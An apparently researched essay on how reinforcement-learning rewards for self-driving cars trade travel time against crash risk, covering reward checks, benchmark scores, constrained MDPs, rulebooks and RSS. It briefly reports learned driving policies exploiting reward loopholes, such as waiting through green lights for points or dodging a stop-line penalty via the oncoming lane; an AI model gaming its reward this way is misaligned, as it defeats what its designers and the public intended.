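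The choice of paths to compare limits all of these methods. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when a planner proposes manoeuvres that are different enough for preferences to be useful. If every proposal brakes at the same moment, even a perfect rater cannot teach the car when to brake earlier. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that success depends critically on how informative the pairs are and how well the comparisons reflect people's real preferences. For speed and safety, an informative pair would differ in travel time and in a known probability of injury, as in the invented questions about three minutes. Raters cannot make that comparison from five-second clips that show no probabilities.

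A planner tuned by DPO also has no separate reward function that an engineer could read. It still trades time against risk whenever it chooses a speed, but engineers have to infer the rate of that trade-off from its choices, as they would for a human driver. This is easier with a planner, which can drive the same street a million times in simulation, with the risk changed slightly each time.

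## How published driving rewards weigh a crash, and how to test them

When engineers write a reward by hand, anyone can read the weight it gives a crash and calculate what that weight implies, before training begins. Knox and colleagues did this for 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. Their results describe research systems of that period, not the cars that carry passengers today.

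They turned their criticisms into eight checks that a designer can apply to any reward.

| Check | What the designer looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for how the car drives, not for what the trip achieves | Clear in 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip that scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that the reward accepts and people would not | 9 of 9 rewards |
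| Loopholes | Learned behaviour that earns points without doing the job | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that earns or loses no points | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms that penalise the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Weights adjusted until the car drove well | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No published discount factor, step length or similar detail | 9 of 10 papers |

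A reward that fails any of the top four checks is flawed, while failing any of the bottom four suggests that it may be.

### Shaping and tuning

*Reward shaping* means adding points for behaviour that usually helps, on top of the *true reward*, which measures only outcomes. Designers are tempted to do this because the most important outcomes, such as arriving, come late, and the car would otherwise get no hints along the way. In the papers, researchers rewarded overtaking and keeping a large distance from other vehicles, and penalised steering away from straight ahead or changing lanes. Each of these hints is wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

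True outcomes can also conflict with one another, but that is less of a problem. If the weights are right, burning extra fuel to avoid a collision makes the trip better overall. A car that accepts more danger to stay in the middle of its lane, however, gives up safety for something the designer rewarded only to guide it toward good driving. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged, but they require the designer to write down the true reward separately. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight stated the true reward separately.

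All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated this until satisfied. The final weight of a crash therefore depends on the learning algorithm and on how long each trial ran, so it does not represent anybody's view of how bad a crash is. The weight may also work badly with a different algorithm or in a different town. Knox and colleagues accept tuning when the designer adjusts only a separate shaping reward, or when watching the car changes the designer's mind about which outcomes matter.

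Researchers also copy weights from one another. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an earlier paper's weights for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. Copying makes experiments easier to compare, but a crash penalty can then be reused without anyone rechecking whether it is right.

### A crash against a parked car

The check on the order of preference compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone would prefer the parked car, so a sensible reward should give it the higher return. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth paper's task, collisions seem to be impossible), and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return.

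The table shows four of the nine, including the two that passed.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Finished trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator paper, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Crossing junctions with a blocked view, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The CARLA reward adds one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car, the same amount it adds for 0.02 millimetres of progress. CIRL subtracts 100 points for hitting a pedestrian but adds 60 points every tenth of a second at 60 km/h, so the car makes up for the penalty in less than a fifth of a second.

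Knox and colleagues had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, and other assumptions would change the figures somewhat. They would hardly rescue rewards that miss by this much. (The LeTS-Drive figure of −2,342 follows from its published formula. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the speed of the crash, but their final result for this reward agrees with −2,342.)

### How many kilometres per crash

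Passing that check is not enough, because a reward can rank a certain crash below parking and still accept a very high chance of one. The indifference-point test measures how high. It adds a third trip, in which the car arrives safely, and asks what probability of success p makes the risky trip exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(finished) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

The continuity axiom guarantees that such a p exists. At that point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. If a full trip is L kilometres long, the distance per crash is

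D = (p/(1 − p) + ½) × L.

Suppose a finished 10 km trip earns 100 points, half a trip earns 50, parking earns nothing and a crash deducts 500. A trip that ends in a crash halfway has a return of 50 − 500 = −450, so p = 450/550, or about 0.82. That is 4.5 finished trips per crash, so D is 50 km, including the 5 km driven before the crash. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 50 km.

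When parking earns nothing and points for progress accumulate evenly, D is the crash penalty divided by the points per kilometre, here 500/10, or 50 km. For D to reach 500,000 km per crash, the penalty would have to be 5 million points.

By this test, driving is acceptable under the LeTS-Drive reward even with a crash every 1.02 km, and under the junction reward even with one every 0.11 km. Under the other seven, it is acceptable even if every trip ends in a crash halfway. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often 16- and 17-year-old Americans crash when they are over the legal alcohol limit. All nine rewards allow more frequent crashes than that, and the strictest allows them about 2,000 times as often. The estimate is very rough, since it multiplies the age group's crash rate by 37, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. One of the nine papers was about a racing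 game, so its reward shouldn't count as a failure of road safety.

The result can depend on details of the crash, such as its speed. LeTS-Drive's penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, and Knox and colleagues assumed a crash at the car's average speed of about 5 km/h. At 50 km/h the penalty would be 83 times as large, and the same calculation would give about 87 km per crash, which is a much better standard but still a terrible one.

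The test compares driving with not driving, but a similar calculation can compare two ways of driving, which is what the trade-off between speed and safety usually concerns. The LeTS-Drive reward subtracts one point per second, so hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h counts the same as 193,000 seconds, or 54 hours. If only one in ten such collisions were fatal, the official American prices would equate one to about 65,000 hours, more than a thousand times as much. In the junction reward, a collision counts the same as 200 seconds of delay. Neither team was designing a car for city streets at 50 km/h, but an engineer who reused their weights there would get these trade-offs.

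### Why designers do not simply raise the penalty

A penalty of 5 million points per crash makes learning hard. A beginner that crashes every 10 km would lose about 500,000 points per kilometre, while a parked car loses nothing. Parking is the better choice for a driver that bad, so the algorithm learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

Rare crashes also make the average return hard to measure. Suppose the car has reached the target of 500,000 km per crash, which is one crash in 50,000 trips. With a penalty of 5 million points, the return per trip has a standard deviation of about 22,000 points, compared with the 100 points a trip earns. Measuring the average to within about 10 points (one standard error) takes 5 million trips, or 50 million kilometres.

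Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually. In the 10 km example, a car that crashes every 10 km still gains from driving if the penalty is below 100 points. Once it manages 1,000 km per crash, the penalty can rise to nearly 10,000, and it can keep rising as the car improves, up to 5 million. The true reward has the 5 million penalty from the beginning, and the lower penalty is a temporary form of shaping that is removed before training ends. The designer should therefore report the return with the full penalty at every stage. If training stops while the penalty is still 10,000, the car has been trained with a reward that makes a crash every 1,000 km acceptable.

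Under the full penalty, a car that never reaches 500,000 km per crash will end up parked. This is the right result if people want that standard.

### How later designs price a collision

Abouelazm and colleagues review a similar set of rewards and find that many teams subtract a fixed amount for any collision, so a slow scrape gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Others vary the penalty with what the car hits, with the damage or, as in LeTS-Drive, with the square of the speed. Damage is easy to read off in a simulator but extremely hard to calculate on a real road.

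All of these penalties apply only after a collision, so a car that just misses somebody scores as well as one that keeps well clear. The review recommends adding a penalty for danger, such as one based on the *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course. Below some threshold, the penalty might grow in proportion to 1 divided by that time. This would give the car far more feedback than rare crashes do. But by the standards of Knox and colleagues, it is at least close to shaping, because a near miss matters mainly as a sign of risk. The penalty would be less objectionable if the designer calibrated it to the actual probability of injury.

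Abouelazm and colleagues also note that some rewards penalise hard braking to keep passengers comfortable, though a car may need to brake hard to avoid a crash. They call for a framework for validating rewards, which suggests that the field still had no standard method three years after Knox and colleagues published their checks.

Another approach is to multiply instead of add. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, describe two scores of this kind that researchers use to compare planners. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, the score for a 15-second scene is

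score = 100 × (0 after a collision or other serious fault, otherwise 1) × (weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort).

In the CARLA simulator, the *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor below 1 for each infraction. NavSim's score has the same structure.

With the nuPlan formula, no amount of progress makes up for a crash within the same scene, so a crash can never score higher than parking. But the score can't fall below 0, so a crash can lose at most 100 points, and the test depends entirely on what a parked car scores. If a parked car scores 0, driving is never worse than parking, even when a crash is certain. If a finished scene scores 100 and covers 100 metres, a parked car would have to score 99.99998 for driving to outscore parking only when the car averages more than 500,000 km per crash.

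Averaging over many scenes reintroduces the trade-off. Suppose a crash scores zero, and one planner crashes in 1 percent of scenes and scores 93 in the rest, while another crashes in 2 percent and scores 94 in the rest. Their averages are 92.07 and 92.12, so the planner that crashes twice as often ranks higher.

CARLA's driving score fails even the simpler check. If a crash multiplies the score by 0.65, the median that Jaeger and colleagues use for infractions, a car that crashes halfway and stops there scores 32.5, while a parked car scores 0. A car that crashes but finishes the route scores 65, more than a car that gets stuck halfway without hitting anything. Benchmarks can also conflict with each other. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while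 nuPlan doesn't penalize it at all. In nuPlan, running the light may even raise the score, because hard braking lowers the comfort score.

### CaRL's simple reward

Jaeger and colleagues wanted to avoid rewards with many added terms, partly because cars exploit them. Roach, an older CARLA planner, earns points at each moment for driving at the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Some cars trained on this reward learned to wait through green lights, because the next red light would bring more easy points. CaRL's reward is almost entirely the share of the route completed:

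rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T.

RCₜ is the percentage of the route covered in that step, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys a rule such as the speed limit, and lower if it doesn't. Colliding or running a red light ends the trip and subtracts T = 1 point.

The simpler reward allowed training on far more data. When the researchers raised the number of simulated steps per policy update from 256 to 1,024, the driving score of a planner trained on Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2, while the score with CaRL's reward rose from 21 to 38. After 300 million training steps, CaRL scored 64, compared with 22 for the original Roach and 73 for PDM-Lite, a planner with hand-written rules and inside information about the test scenarios. In nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 in recorded traffic and 90.6 in traffic that reacts to the car, the best of the fully learned planners in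 the comparison.

CaRL nevertheless fails the comparison with a parked car, because a trip that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and parking earns 0. Even a car that is bound to crash scores higher than a parked one if it first covers more than 1 percent of the route. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that cars early in training would not learn to stay still. A perfect drive still earns the most, 51 points more than a crash halfway. But a perfect drive is never available on real roads, and the reward goes wrong without one.

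The reward also has no penalty for taking longer. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that most learning algorithms create some urgency through the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The trade-off between speed and safety then depends on a setting that engineers usually choose for other reasons, and the same reward can give time no weight or far too much. Without discounting, a safe trip at 50 km/h earns 100 points however long it takes, so it beats a trip at 60 km/h that carries any extra risk. But suppose the discount factor is 0.99 at each tenth of a second, on a 1 km route where the speed limit allows both speeds. Near the start, driving at 60 km/h would then earn a higher discounted total than a perfectly safe 50, even if it caused a crash about every 900 metres.

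In the CARLA tests, CaRL drove 31 percent faster than PDM-Lite (an average of 16.4 km/h against 12.5) and collided with vehicles at twice the rate. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that driving slowly may help PDM-Lite avoid collisions. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, because PDM-Lite's inside information probably helps too, and in CARLA a collision is counted against a car even when another vehicle hits it from behind.

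### One policy for many weights

Gigaflow, the simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, lets the designer choose the reward weights after training. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for reaching the goal, collisions, position in the lane, red lights, stop signs and harsh movements. Each simulated car gets its own random weights, which the policy receives as an input. A single policy controls every car, so it learns to drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights. An engineer can later make the policy more likely to run a red light by lowering one weight.

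The policy was trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without human driving data. When the researchers gave every car weights that put safety first, a car covered more than 3 million km between incidents on average. American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 km, though ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco had a crash every 24,800 km in one study. The comparison favours the software because all the surrounding cars used the same policy with the same cautious weights, and the simulation included few of a real car's sensor problems. In nuPlan, in traffic it did not control, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers attribute all of them to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, to pedestrians who do not react, or to other vehicles running red lights.

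Gigaflow also makes it cheaper to measure rare crashes. It simulates 7.2 million km per hour for less than $5 per million km, so the 50 million km in the earlier example would take about seven hours and cost less than $250. However, the simulated crash rate may not match the real one.

Jaeger and colleagues object that learning so many driving styles may be wasteful, and that somebody still has to tune the weights afterwards. Their best planner scored 93.1 in nuPlan's reactive traffic after a billion steps of training, while Gigaflow's needed a trillion to reach 93.8. Some later projects have kept Gigaflow's design. *Pictura* (2026) uses eleven Gigaflow-style reward terms, including a new penalty for exceeding the speed limit by more than 2 metres per second. It draws most weights at random for each car, but fixes the weights on speed and on each time step.

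In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and published their reward weights. A car earns 0.25 points at each waypoint, with up to eight waypoints about five seconds apart, plus a tiny bonus for moving. A collision with a vehicle subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v) points, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 50 km/h and the maximum weight, a car loses 2.4 points for a crash and earns 2.1 for a full trip of 560 metres. Crashing halfway then scores worse than parking, so the reward passes the simpler check, though it would fail with a weight below about 0.4. But even at the maximum weight, driving scores better than parking as long as the car averages more than about 630 metres between crashes. To raise that distance to the American average of 829,000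 km, C would have to be about 1.3 million.

Gigaflow's cars could go 3 million km between incidents even if its weights are of a similar size, because the test measures which risks a reward would accept, not how often a car has to take them. In most traffic, a skilled driver can avoid a crash by giving up very little progress, so even a small penalty is enough. As evidence of this, Sisask and colleagues found that cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but that raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. Collisions also depended on the other driver. In 49 percent of them, at least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1, compared with about 19 percent of random pairs.

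How well a planner avoids crashes depends on its training as well as its reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), planners trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 43 percent of one set of tests, compared with 3 percent for planners trained on 10,000. A low crash rate is therefore poor evidence that the reward weighs crashes correctly. The weight matters when driving more safely makes a trip noticeably longer, as in the choice between 50 and 60 km/h, so a car could be excellent at avoiding obvious collisions and still choose the wrong speed on every street.

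The Tartu cars' reward had both a loophole and a missing outcome. The penalty for running a red light applied only to a car that crossed the stop line in its own lane, so some cars drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This explained about 16 percent of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected. The reward had no penalty for ignoring a give-way line, and when the researchers hid these lines from the cars in 63 test scenarios, the cars' yielding changed in only one. In CARLA, the Tartu planners had driving scores of about 30 or below, compared with more than 90 for Gigaflow.

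### A wrong number or no number

Almost all of these failures come from badly chosen numbers. The reward in the CARLA paper gives 1,000 points per kilometre, so with a crash penalty of 500 million points, one crash would cancel the reward for 500,000 km of driving. Other failures come from the form of the reward, such as a fixed penalty that ignores severity or a score that cannot fall below zero. A different single number, such as one that subtracts more for worse injuries and has no floor, would solve those too. These failures are therefore not evidence that no suitable number exists.

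To find out whether a single number can express the trade-off, researchers would have to test people's preferences instead of the rewards. Suppose a passenger says that staying parked is as good as a fast trip with a 1 in 50,000 chance of a crash, and that a safe slow trip is as good as a fast trip with a 1 in 500,000 chance of the same kind of crash. If a safe fast trip has a utility of 1 and a crash has a utility of 0, parking has a utility of 1 − 1/50,000 and the safe slow trip has a utility of 1 − 1/500,000. Researchers then ask what chance of that crash would make the slow trip only as good as parking. The answer should be about 1/50,000 − 1/500,000, or roughly 1 in 55,600.

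If a passenger gives roughly that answer, a single number can express their preferences, at least for these trips, and a reward that doesn't match them has the wrong weights. If the passenger says 1 in 10,000, sees the conflict and still stands by all three answers, no utility function over these trips fits, so tuning the penalty is pointless. The same is true of a passenger who gives safety lexical priority over time. Hess and colleagues tested rail passengers with questions of this kind, but the result was inconclusive.

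## Limits, rankings and separate rewards instead of one sum

An engineer can write an objective for a car without stating how many minutes a death is worth. The engineer can limit the expected harm and let the car drive as fast as the limit allows, or rank safety above speed, so that speed matters only between equally safe options. A third method is to keep minutes and risk as separate rewards and choose among the resulting policies later. Each method still tends to imply an exchange rate between time and deaths, although critics of scalar reward often propose one of them as a replacement.

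### A limit on expected harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions and policies, but more than one reward function. The car maximises the expected return from one reward while keeping the expected return from each of the others above a threshold:

maximise J₀(π) subject to J₁(π) ≥ θ₁, …, Jₙ(π) ≥ θₙ.

Suppose a city allows 8 expected deaths per hundred million trips in the 10 km example. If deaths rise with the fourth power of speed, they reach the limit at 47.6 km/h, so the car drives at that speed. The limit implies a price for a death even though nobody has named one.

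To find it, let T(v) be the hours a trip takes at speed v, D(v) the expected deaths per trip, and d the limit. The *Lagrangian* combines them using a number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which cannot be negative:

L(v, λ) = T(v) + λ × (D(v) − d).

Imagine that an opponent picks λ to make L as large as possible after the car has picked its speed. If the car exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L infinite. If the car stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than L = T(v). The speed with the lowest L against this opponent is therefore the fastest one the limit allows. At that speed, a tiny change in v leaves L unchanged, so the derivatives satisfy T′ + λD′ = 0, and

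λ = −T′(v) / D′(v).

λ is the number of hours saved per extra death if the city relaxed the limit slightly. Economists call this exchange rate the *shadow price* of the limit. Here T = 10/v and D′ = 4D/v, so λ = 10/(4dv), or about 657,000 hours per death. By coincidence, that is almost the rate implied by the official American values.

The rate changes from road to road, though, even if the limit stays the same.

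| Road | Speed that meets the limit | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the usual risk at every speed | 67 km/h | 465,000 hours |
| The usual risk | 48 km/h | 657,000 hours |
| Four times the usual risk at every speed | 34 km/h | 929,000 hours |

The car gives up twice as much time to prevent a death on the most dangerous road as on the safest, although nobody decided that it should. If those two roads carry equal traffic, the city could set one limit for their combined deaths. The best speeds would then be about 62 km/h on the safest road and 36 km/h on the most dangerous, and the car would give up 689,000 hours per death prevented on both. Total deaths would stay the same, and travellers would save about half a million hours per hundred million trips on each road. But deaths on the dangerous road would rise from 8 to about 10. Separate limits make travel slower overall,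 but they protect the people who live on the most dangerous road, which may be a good reason to have them.

Traffic changes the rate too. In a queue moving at 30 km/h, expected deaths are far below the limit and λ is zero, so the car would force its way into a gap to save a second as long as its average risk stayed below the limit. If better software cut the risk at every speed by 90 percent, the car would speed up to 85 km/h and just as many people would die as before. With fixed prices for time and death, the same improvement reduced deaths by 37 percent.

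Geisslinger and colleagues' planner avoids some of this by combining a limit with a sum. It weighs risk against comfort and progress among the paths that meet its limit, so being safer than the limit requires still counts in a path's favor. But the engineer has to choose both the limit and the weights.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose the car can drive only at 40, 50 or 60 km/h. Driving at 40 causes 4 deaths per hundred million trips and driving at 50 causes 9.8, so 40 is the only single speed that meets the limit of 8. Because the limit applies to the average, the car can also just meet it by picking 50 at random on 69 percent of trips and 40 on the rest. Its trips then take 12.9 minutes on average instead of 15, and no other policy that meets the limit is faster.

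The implied exchange rate is now about 870,000 hours, where driving at 40 and driving at 50 are equally good. Putting this rate into an ordinary reward doesn't guarantee that the car will obey the limit, because always driving at 50 is also optimal for that reward and breaks the limit. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the mistake of assuming such a guarantee the scalarization fallacy. The right multiplier makes the best constrained policy one of the optimal policies, but it doesn't rule out the others.

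The same difficulty affects learning. A natural procedure is to train a car, raise λ if it causes too many expected deaths, lower λ if it causes fewer than the limit, and repeat. With three speeds, the car always chooses 50 when λ is slightly below 870,000 hours and always chooses 40 when λ is slightly above, so the procedure keeps switching between those speeds and never settles on the mixture. Szepesvári recommends adjusting λ quickly and the policy slowly, and observes that nearly all published algorithms with two learning speeds do the reverse. His recommended approach converged in a toy simulation, though slowly, and he knew of no complete proof that it works in general.

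With n limits, there is always an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, so a car needs little randomness. Even so, Szepesvári thinks people would be reluctant to accept randomisation in autonomous driving because it makes decisions difficult to explain and to account for. If a car killed a child at 50 km/h, the parents would not be satisfied to hear that it chose its speed at random and had drawn 40 for the previous trip. But the best policy without randomness can be much slower. Even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

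In the 10 km example, the car needs to randomize only because it has just three speeds to choose from. Each extra km/h saves less time and adds more deaths than the last, so if the car could drive at any speed, a steady 47.6 km/h would take less time on average than any mixture of speeds with the same expected deaths. Mixtures help when the options are separate, such as overtaking or waiting.

### Whether a limit escapes scalar reward

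Hamidi and Deacon claim that no scalar reward, maximised in expectation, can represent a constrained goal. They argue that a constrained goal may require a random policy, whereas every scalar reward has at least one optimal policy that is not random. They also argue that a constrained goal can violate independence, the axiom that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles must not change which is better.

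Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the violation with an abstract example, and the three speeds give a driving version. With a limit of 8 deaths per hundred million trips, always driving at 40 is better than always driving at 50, because 50 breaks the limit. If half of the trips in each policy are replaced with trips at 40, the first policy is unchanged, but the second now drives at 50 only half the time. The second policy then causes 6.9 deaths per hundred million trips, which is within the limit, and it is faster than the first, so the preference reverses.

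Continuity, the axiom that requires a break-even point, also fails. The 69 percent mixture is better than always driving at 40, which is better than always driving at 60. Continuity therefore requires some chance of switching from the mixture to 60 that makes the result as good as always driving at 40. But the mixture already uses up the limit, so any chance of switching to 60 exceeds it.

The claim is therefore correct about the complete ranking of policies. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result for a wider class of goals, which depend on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. *Stationary* rewards, which depend on the state and action but not on time, cannot express all of these goals. An engineer who keeps adjusting λ during training is using a non-stationary reward, so the result does not rule out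 that approach.

The result matters less for the trade-off between speed and safety than it seems to. An engineer usually wants one good policy, and when the car can drive at any speed, a plain sum with a rate of 657,000 hours gives the same speed as the limit, 47.6 km/h. The engineer has to recalculate the rate for each road, which is inconvenient but possible.

It is also doubtful that many people's goals have this form. Hamidi and Deacon have in mind an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget, since temperature and blood chemistry have lethal limits. Road deaths have no similar threshold at 8 per hundred million trips. The ninth death is as bad as the eighth, and it would be hard to justify accepting a rate of 7.99 to save a few seconds but rejecting 8.01 however many hours it saved. Regulators have good reasons to set limits, because a limit is easy to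 state and a company either meets it or doesn't. This makes a limit a practical way to enforce a judgement about time and risk, but a single number may still be able to express that judgement.

### Rules in order of priority

nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, used a ranking instead of a sum. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe its method. A *rule* is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, this could be the time the car spends above the limit. For harm, it could be the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting somebody at least slows down as much as possible.

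A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if the following holds:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In words, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If every rule has its own place in the order, this is lexical priority. A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked and let the manufacturer decide between them. Rules of equal rank can be combined in a weighted sum, so the method uses exchange rates for small matters but not for large ones.

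For example, when a stationary vehicle blocks part of the road, a car can squeeze past within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. The planner crossed the boundary when Censi and colleagues ranked clearance above lane keeping, and stayed in its lane when they reversed the order. They reported that nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, with human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom.

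A ranking always gives the car an answer, even when every option is bad, whereas a limit may be impossible to meet. But a strict ranking can produce harsh results. In one experiment, the planner registered two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 34 km/h and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and crashed at a lower speed. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed. Under that ranking, any reduction in the car's own blame outweighs any increase in the speed of a crash caused by someone else. Censi and colleagues think that regulators, not engineers, should set such priorities after public discussion.

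*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) also puts safety first, but it defines safety by physical distances. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. One of its rules concerns following another car. Let v_r be the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car must keep a distance of at least

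d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. As *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains, ρ is the rear car's response time, a its greatest acceleration, b_min its hardest comfortable braking, and b_max the hardest emergency braking. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and only then brakes comfortably. If no car does anything worse than this, there is provably no collision.

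A car can combine this rule with an ordinary reward. One controller drives however its designers choose, while a monitor checks the distance and hands control to a simple braking controller whenever the distance is too short. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, notes that RSS is more a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than a way of driving safely.

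The choice of parameters determines the trade-off between speed and safety. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and emergency braking of 8 m/s². The required distance is 22.8 metres if comfortable braking is set at 4 m/s², but only 13.6 metres if it is set at 6 m/s². If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required distance, a lane carries about 1,800 cars an hour in the first case and 2,700 in the second. The proof holds for both values. However, the shorter distance relies on harder braking, which a car may not manage on a wet road, and neither distance protects it if the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops faster than brakes could stop it.

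RSS's supporters openly want both safety and progress. *Vision Zero* (2019) states that the rules should allow agile driving, because overly defensive cars would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. RSS does not state an exchange rate, but a society that chose RSS's parameters would still be deciding how much delay to accept for how much safety.

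### Priority when nothing is certain

A rulebook ranks outcomes, but a car has to choose before it knows the outcome. If the top rule is to minimise *expected* harm, progress almost never affects the choice, because it can only break exact ties. Such ties are rare because nearly every choice of speed, lane or route changes the chance of harm at least slightly, and a computer that calculates risks to many decimal places will almost always detect the difference.

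Philosophers know that uncertainty is a problem for absolute moral prohibitions. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) discuss a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether he intends to kill them, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong still needs to know how likely the skier's innocence must be for the prohibition to apply.

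*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) extends the problem to every view on which one kind of reason always outweighs another. Such a view can handle risk in three ways. It can give the higher reason priority whenever the probability of violating it is above zero, which is absurdly demanding. It can give the higher reason priority only when that probability is one, but almost nothing is certain, so the priority would almost never matter. Or it can set a threshold and let lesser reasons count when the probability is below it.

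A threshold is the most promising of these for a car, and it matches the common view that the ordinary risks of driving are too small to worry about. The rulebook's clearance rule already has one. It measures how far the car comes within a chosen distance of an obstacle and gives zero beyond that distance, so the car can make progress without violating the rule.

Huemer's objection is that a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose a city forbids any act with more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, however much time it saves. A 10 km trip at 60 km/h has a chance of about one in five million, so the city permits each trip. But five such trips together have a chance slightly above one in a million, so a commuter who planned a week of them at once would be planning something forbidden. A company that plans a hundred million such trips can expect about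 20 deaths.

The effect of the threshold also depends on how the car divides up the dangers. Suppose the car ignores any danger with a chance below one in ten million per trip. At 60 km/h, the chance of a death is about twice that, so the car takes it into account. But if its software lists pedestrians, cyclists and passengers separately, and each group has a third of the risk, each risk is below the threshold and the car ignores all three. Barrington argues in *Deontological decision theory* (2022) that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously impairs a person's ability to decide rationally.

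An absolutist might answer that only intended harm is absolutely forbidden, and that nobody who drives to work intends to kill a pedestrian. Huemer replies that people can't be completely certain even of their own intentions. A simpler problem for cars is that hardly any harm from ordinary driving is intended, so a prohibition on intended harm doesn't help decide whether to drive at 40 or 60.

The city could instead apply its threshold to the risk per kilometre. This rate stays the same however many trips a person takes, so the commuter's problem disappears. But somebody who believes that no number of saved minutes can outweigh a death has no reason to care about the rate, because the fleet still kills people to save time. The city could also limit each car's expected harm with a yearly risk budget and require the car to slow down once the budget is used up. To save the most time within that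 budget, the car should use the same exchange rate between hours saved and expected deaths on every road, all year.

Thresholds are useful as rough safeguards, for instance to stop a car from driving through a very small gap because of a badly estimated reward. But they do not justify the idea that safety has strict priority over speed, because below the threshold the car must still either weigh time against risk or ignore the risk, and ignoring it leads to the problems above.

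### The dispute over "Scalar reward is not enough"

Critics of scalar reward have also proposed keeping the objectives apart. In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the car receives a list of rewards at each step, so the value of a policy is a list too:

J(π) = (J₁(π), J₂(π), …, Jₙ(π)).

A separate function f then combines the list, and the best policy is the one with the highest f(J(π)). The function can be a weighted sum or take another form, and the engineer can choose it after training.

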